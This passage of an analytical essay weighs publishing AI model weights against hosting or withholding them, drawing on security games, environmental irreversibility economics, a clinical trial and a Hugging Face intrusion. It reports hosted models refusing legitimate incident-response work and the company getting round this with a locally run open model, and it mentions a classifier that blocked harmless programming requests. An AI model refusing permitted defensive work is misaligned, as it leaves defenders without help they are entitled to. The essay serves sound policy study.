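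The shares are more useful for showing which inputs matter. Hosting was best in 25.3% of cases in the quarter of combinations where attackers were slowest to find substitutes, and in 12.9% in the quarter where they were fastest. Opportunistic misuse made a bigger difference. Hosting was best in 2.5% of cases where such misuse was mildest and 38.2% where it was worst. A debate focused on how soon foreign spies will have the capability therefore leaves out a factor that may matter more.

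The baseline is also sensitive to the one-time cost of an irreversible release, which is 0.38 for open weights with safeguards. This policy beats hosting by 0.347, so raising the cost to 0.73 would make hosting better. Nobody has measured this cost, and anyone who fears a pandemic would probably set it far higher. The discount rate has the opposite effect. At 35% a year, harm that attackers do in ten years counts for only 3% as much as the same harm today, which is hard to defend when the harm is a death.

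### The Oracle's Gambit

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), also published in July, uses a different kind of model, a game, to support early access for defenders. An AI company first decides whether to give a new AI model to a defender and an attacker at once, give it to the defender first, or withhold it from both. The defender and attacker then race to deal with the same software flaws.

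An attacker only has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it, send it out, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. The attacker can also discover the flaw by studying the fix.

A player's chance of completing the next step each week depends on the AI model they use, and the average number of weeks a step takes is 1 divided by that chance. With Mythos Preview, the attacker has a 0.31 weekly chance of finding a flaw and a 0.26 weekly chance of writing an exploit, so he needs about 7 weeks on average. With the same model, the defender needs about 10 weeks to send out a fix. If the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, he needs almost 12 weeks, and the defender will usually send out the fix first.

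Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers, but hardly benefit when both sides get a better one. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, the defender's score rose only from −13.79 to −13.22, and attacks became more frequent. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had Opus 4.6, the defender's score was −9.47.

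In the game, the best head start for the release of Mythos Preview was 24 weeks. Some real-world evidence suggests that a head start can be useful. Anthropic gave Mozilla, which makes Firefox, early access to the model. Landolt and colleagues cite Mozilla's report that it found and fixed 271 flaws, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

The 24-week head start is much less certain than the general advice to give defenders the model first. Landolt and colleagues got the weekly chances by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and estimate the chances from benchmark results. They also had to choose the penalty for delay themselves. The best head start fell to 12 weeks when the game had one software flaw instead of two. Giving defenders the model first remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of the runs that randomly varied the estimated chances, but these runs did not test the structure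 of the game.

The attacker in *The Oracle's Gambit* cannot get an equivalent model from anyone else during the head start, whereas Commey's attackers are always looking for one. At Commey's baseline rate, there is a 65% chance that they still have no substitute after 24 weeks. If finding one took five months on average, the chance would be 33%. If a developer promised defenders a 24-week head start, its ability to keep that promise would often depend on its rivals.

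Landolt and colleagues also leave out opportunistic attackers and any disadvantage of being unable to recall a model. Their game covers the order in which people get access, so it cannot show whether the eventual public release should be hosted or open.

### What delay is worth against a permanent harm

If rivals will publish an equivalent model anyway, withholding a model only delays access to its capabilities. How much the delay helps depends on what people do with the extra time.

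Suppose open weights would create a 1% chance each year of a deadly pandemic for the ten years that people use them. One developer refuses to publish them, but another publishes an equivalent model six months later. The table shows the chance of the pandemic during the ten years after the weights become public.

| **What happens** | **Chance of the pandemic** |
|---|---|
| The first developer publishes at once | 9.5% |
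| Six months' delay, and the hazard is unchanged | 9.5% |
| Six months' delay, and new defences halve the hazard | 4.9% |
| Six months' delay, and new defences remove 90% of the hazard | 1.0% |

In the second row, the delay postpones the danger without reducing it. People who would have died get six more months of life, but nobody is saved in the long run. The delay would reduce the risk slightly if the danger ended on a fixed date, for example with the arrival of a universal vaccine in ten years. People would then be exposed for nine and a half years instead of ten, and the chance would fall from 9.5% to 9.1%.

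The last two rows assume that six months is enough to build the defences. This is realistic for software. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, a defender with Mythos Preview needs about 19 weeks to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix to all users. This is why AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time.

Biological defences take longer. Suppose a three-year programme would remove 90% of the hazard, with its effect growing steadily from the first day. After six months it would have removed 15%. If the work then stopped, the chance of the pandemic would be 8.1%. If the work continued, the delay would still mean that the defences were six months further along when the danger began.

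The time gained by withholding is also wasted if nobody starts work on defenses until the dangerous model is public. A developer can make this less likely by telling governments and defenders what its model can do, even if it withholds the weights.

Defenders also need the model for some defences, but not for others. Mozilla could not have used Mythos Preview to find its 271 flaws if Anthropic had withheld the model from everyone. Companies that sell synthetic DNA, by contrast, can start screening their orders without a new model, so withholding one from everyone could still give them useful time.

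## Can withholding a model also cause permanent losses?

A developer that withholds a dangerous model also keeps it from people who would have used it well, and some of their losses may be permanent. Economists know this problem from environmental policy, where both pollution and the measures against it can be hard to undo.

### Two irreversibilities in environmental policy

Suppose a government makes coal-fired power stations install scrubbers, which clean the exhaust gas. If the pollution later turns out to be harmless, nobody gets the money back, so there is a reason to wait for more information. But if the government waits and the pollution turns out to be harmful, the damaged lakes and forests may never recover, which is a reason to act early. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both kinds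 of irreversibility, and that they support opposite decisions.

In his main model, a pollutant builds up and slowly decays. Everyone knows how much damage a ton does today, but that amount will rise and fall unpredictably. The government can pay once to end all emissions for good, and has to decide when.

In one example, the policy costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year, or about $6,667 per yearly ton. The discount rate is 4%, and 2% of the pollutant decays each year. If a ton does θ dollars of damage a year, permanently cutting yearly emissions by one ton is worth θ/(0.04 × 0.06). Without uncertainty, the policy pays for itself once θ reaches $16. If the damage fluctuates by about 20% a year, the government should wait until θ reaches $32, and at 40%, about $60.

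If the pollutant never decayed, the threshold would fall from $16 to about $11 without uncertainty, and from $32 to about $21 with fluctuations of 20%. Permanent damage is a reason to act sooner, but uncertainty still roughly doubles the threshold. Pindyck explains that adopting the policy permanently commits society to the cost of lower emissions, whereas waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution.

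Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, object that permanent damage has too little influence in such models because it creates no option value of its own. In their model, an economy that has polluted too much must either wait for the pollution to decay naturally or pay for a single large clean-up. If the clean-up costs less than about $10 a ton, the economy should pollute more than it would if it ignored both irreversibilities, because it can afford to correct a mistake. At higher costs it should pollute less. They took a cost of $27.28 from William Nordhaus's DICE climate model, so the permanence of the damage mattered more in their calibration.

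Other economists have often found the reverse. *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* (Sims and Finnoff, 2016) reports that unrecoverable policy costs often have the larger effect. There is no general answer, because which effect is larger depends on the costs of action and repair.

### Applying the result to AI models

In Pindyck's model, the precaution is the commitment that nobody can undo, which is a reason to delay it. With AI models, the roles are mostly reversed. Publishing the weights is permanent, while withholding them for another month is a small step that leaves the choice open. His reasoning then favours waiting before publication rather than postponing precautions.

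Some precautions against AI are harder to reverse than one developer's decision to hold back one model. If a law banned open-weight models for ten years, companies that publish them might close and their staff might move to other work. Repealing the law would not bring the companies back. Pindyck's original argument for delay applies much better to a law like that than to the developer's decision.

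Pommeret and Prieur's question about the cost of a clean-up also applies to AI models, though their $10 threshold does not. Paying for defences can reduce the damage done by copies of a published model, even though no payment can remove every copy. A mistaken release is therefore less harmful where defences are quick and cheap, as in much of cybersecurity, than where they are slow and expensive, as in biology.

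### Deaths that earlier access might have prevented

If a model would help doctors save lives, releasing it later does not help the patients who die while the developer withholds it, and their deaths are as permanent as those from an attack.

Bostrom makes the boldest version of this argument in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if they stayed as healthy as 20-year-olds. If launching superintelligence had a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, people's remaining life expectancy would be (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97%.

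Bostrom's calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. It doesn't help decide whether to publish weights, because a hosted system could discover the same cures. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting for safety research, he often finds it best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

He also counts only people who already exist. Bostrom (2003) showed that for a utilitarian who also counts everyone who might live in the future, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

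The evidence on today's medical uses is much more modest. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who deliver much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a language model that checked their notes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment, the result favoured the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a large benefit to a slight harm.

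The medical reference service epocrates reports that deaths and hospital admissions were similar in both groups, although the AI group had more appropriate diagnoses and better treatment plans. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. The tool may have helped that child greatly, but the trial does not show that withholding it would have caused deaths. The trial followed patients for only two weeks, and a newer model might do better than the one it used, GPT-4o.

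The clinics also did not need published weights, because GPT-4o is a hosted model. Open weights matter more to hospitals that are not allowed to send patient data to an outside company. For this reason, *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* tested six open models on French-language records from a Swiss hospital. The models had between 8 and 24 billion weights, because hospitals often lack the computers to run larger ones. A hospital without such computers would lose little if a developer withheld a new model with 753 billion weights, at least until the time when someone would have made a much smaller version of it.

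Deaths are permanent whether they result from publishing a model or from withholding it, so the decision should depend on how many people would die in each case. Suppose that publishing a model would save 2,000 more lives a year than hosting it. A six-month delay in publishing then leads to 1,000 more deaths. If the delay also makes a pandemic that would kill a million people less likely, it is still worthwhile as long as the chance falls by more than 0.1 percentage points.

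### Defences and the Hugging Face incident

Withholding a model can also leave defenders without a tool they need. The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which lasted from 9 to 13 July 2026.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated an intrusion. It wanted AI agents to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, which required them to read real attack commands and malicious code. The company first tried hosted models, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

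Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. With the model's help, it reconstructed the order of events, identified the affected passwords and keys, and separated real damage from decoys. It estimated that this took hours instead of days. None of the attack data left the company.

The disclosure did not name the hosted models, but Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Anthropic had put Fable 5 back online on 1 July with a classifier that blocked more harmless programming requests than before. It is not known whether that classifier caused the refusals.

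In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued from the episode that defenders need open models because they can use them without asking permission. His business depends on such models. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. Hugging Face was more careful in its own disclosure, where it wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

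The incident shows that safeguards on hosted models can hinder legitimate defence at a bad moment. It is weaker evidence that withholding a model causes permanent harm. Hugging Face fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. The intruder had also read some internal data, and that exposure is permanent, but a faster analysis would not have reversed it. The company did not attribute any lasting damage to the refusals.

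The incident also doesn't show that developers should publish their strongest models. GLM-5.2, an open model that was already public, met the need even though it was well behind the best American models. Withholding a more dangerous model would therefore have made no difference here.

The weights did not have to be public. Commey suggests that important organisations could keep an unpublished model on their own servers, or that providers could offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity they have checked. OpenAI (2026) later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models' cyber capabilities. Such access deals with the refusals, but investigators who use a hosted model still have to send it their data. A private copy would solve both problems, but it would add one more place from which someone could steal the weights.

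It is also unclear how much GLM-5.2 contributed. Commey notes that nobody has compared similar investigations with and without an open model, or measured how often hosted models refuse such work. Because the break-in came from an internal test at OpenAI, it is not evidence against either form of public release.

Defenders can usually still build a defence after a delay, but they cannot recover what an attacker destroys in the meantime. Suppose attackers already have a capability that gives them a 2% chance each year of destroying irreplaceable records, and a defence would remove 90% of that risk. If withholding a model delays the defence by six months, the chance of losing the records in that period rises from 0.1% to 1.0%. If the attackers also need the model, however, withholding it may prevent the attack altogether.

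Restricted access can provide much of the benefit, as it did when Mozilla used Mythos Preview to repair Firefox, but it may not reach the volunteers who maintain smaller projects. Commey describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House announced in July 2026 to inform the government and operators of critical infrastructure about software flaws found with AI. Gold Eagle could share a restricted model's results without releasing the model, but its announcement included no figures on repairs.

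### Power that nobody can disperse

A few companies or governments might gain so much power from closed models that nobody could later take it away. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (2024) that the concentration of power in a few technology companies was perhaps AI's biggest danger. They called open models an "antidote" because such models make it easier for competitors to enter the market.

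A company's dominance is usually not permanent, because a rival may build a better product or a court may break the company up. Power would become permanent if its holders could use AI to keep every rival from catching up or to suppress all opposition. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, so even a small chance of one deserves attention. But no such case exists, and the evidence is limited to milder forms of dependence.

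When a model's weights are withheld, its users can be cut off. When the US government had Fable 5 switched off in June 2026, customers around the world lost access for 19 days. Governments also worry about being cut off themselves. Commey reports that a US memorandum from the same month requires national security agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or substantially change their essential systems on its own. Holding the weights protects an agency or company from this, but a private copy obtained under contract works as well as a public one.

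Open weights also limit what companies can charge. Commey cites AISI's estimates that, at advertised prices, a long simulated cyberattack costs about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Customers with a cheap alternative are harder to exploit, even if it is less capable.

It is much less certain that open weights would stop someone from seizing lasting control. The best open models are months behind the best public ones, and companies keep stronger models to themselves. A government or company with far more chips can also run many more copies of any published model than its opponents can. Users of open models depend on somebody to publish the next one. A company may even publish weights to strengthen its own position, for example by making its model the standard everyone else builds on.

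Publishing dangerous weights also gives power to people who should not have it. If the aim is to prevent a monopoly, publishing somewhat weaker models may achieve much of the benefit at less risk.

Commey's baseline favours hosting because it sets the one-time losses from hosted access, such as political capture of the provider, at zero. As these losses rose from the low end of his range to the high end, the share of combinations in which hosting was the best policy fell from 25.8% to 12.7%. He also notes that a company earns money from restricting access whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer, so its judgment that a model is too dangerous to publish needs outside scrutiny.

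Open weights clearly prevent one smaller permanent loss. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies often retire old hosted models, after which nobody outside the company can repeat the research that used them. If the company also deletes the weights, the loss is permanent. An archive open only to researchers would also prevent this loss.

### The limits of releasing later

A developer can usually publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a published one. If wrongly withholding a model and wrongly publishing it would otherwise be equally harmful, this asymmetry favours withholding.

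A developer can release a withheld model later, but that restores access only from then on. If newer models will replace a model after three years, withholding it for one year permanently loses about a third of its benefit. The chance to release it can also disappear if the developer goes bankrupt or a new law forbids publication. If a monopoly has become entrenched in the meantime, publishing an old model is unlikely to break it.

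In the earlier extension of Acemoglu and Lensman's model, publishing a model instead of hosting it added 0.45 a year to the expected loss. Suppose that hosting leaves a 0.1% chance each year that someone gains permanent control, causing a loss to society of 1,000. If publishing removed this danger completely, it would prevent an expected loss of 1 a year, which is more than the 0.45 it adds. If publishing removed only a tenth of the danger, it would prevent only 0.1 a year, and the developer should host the model. Nobody has measured how large the danger is or how much of it open weights would remove.
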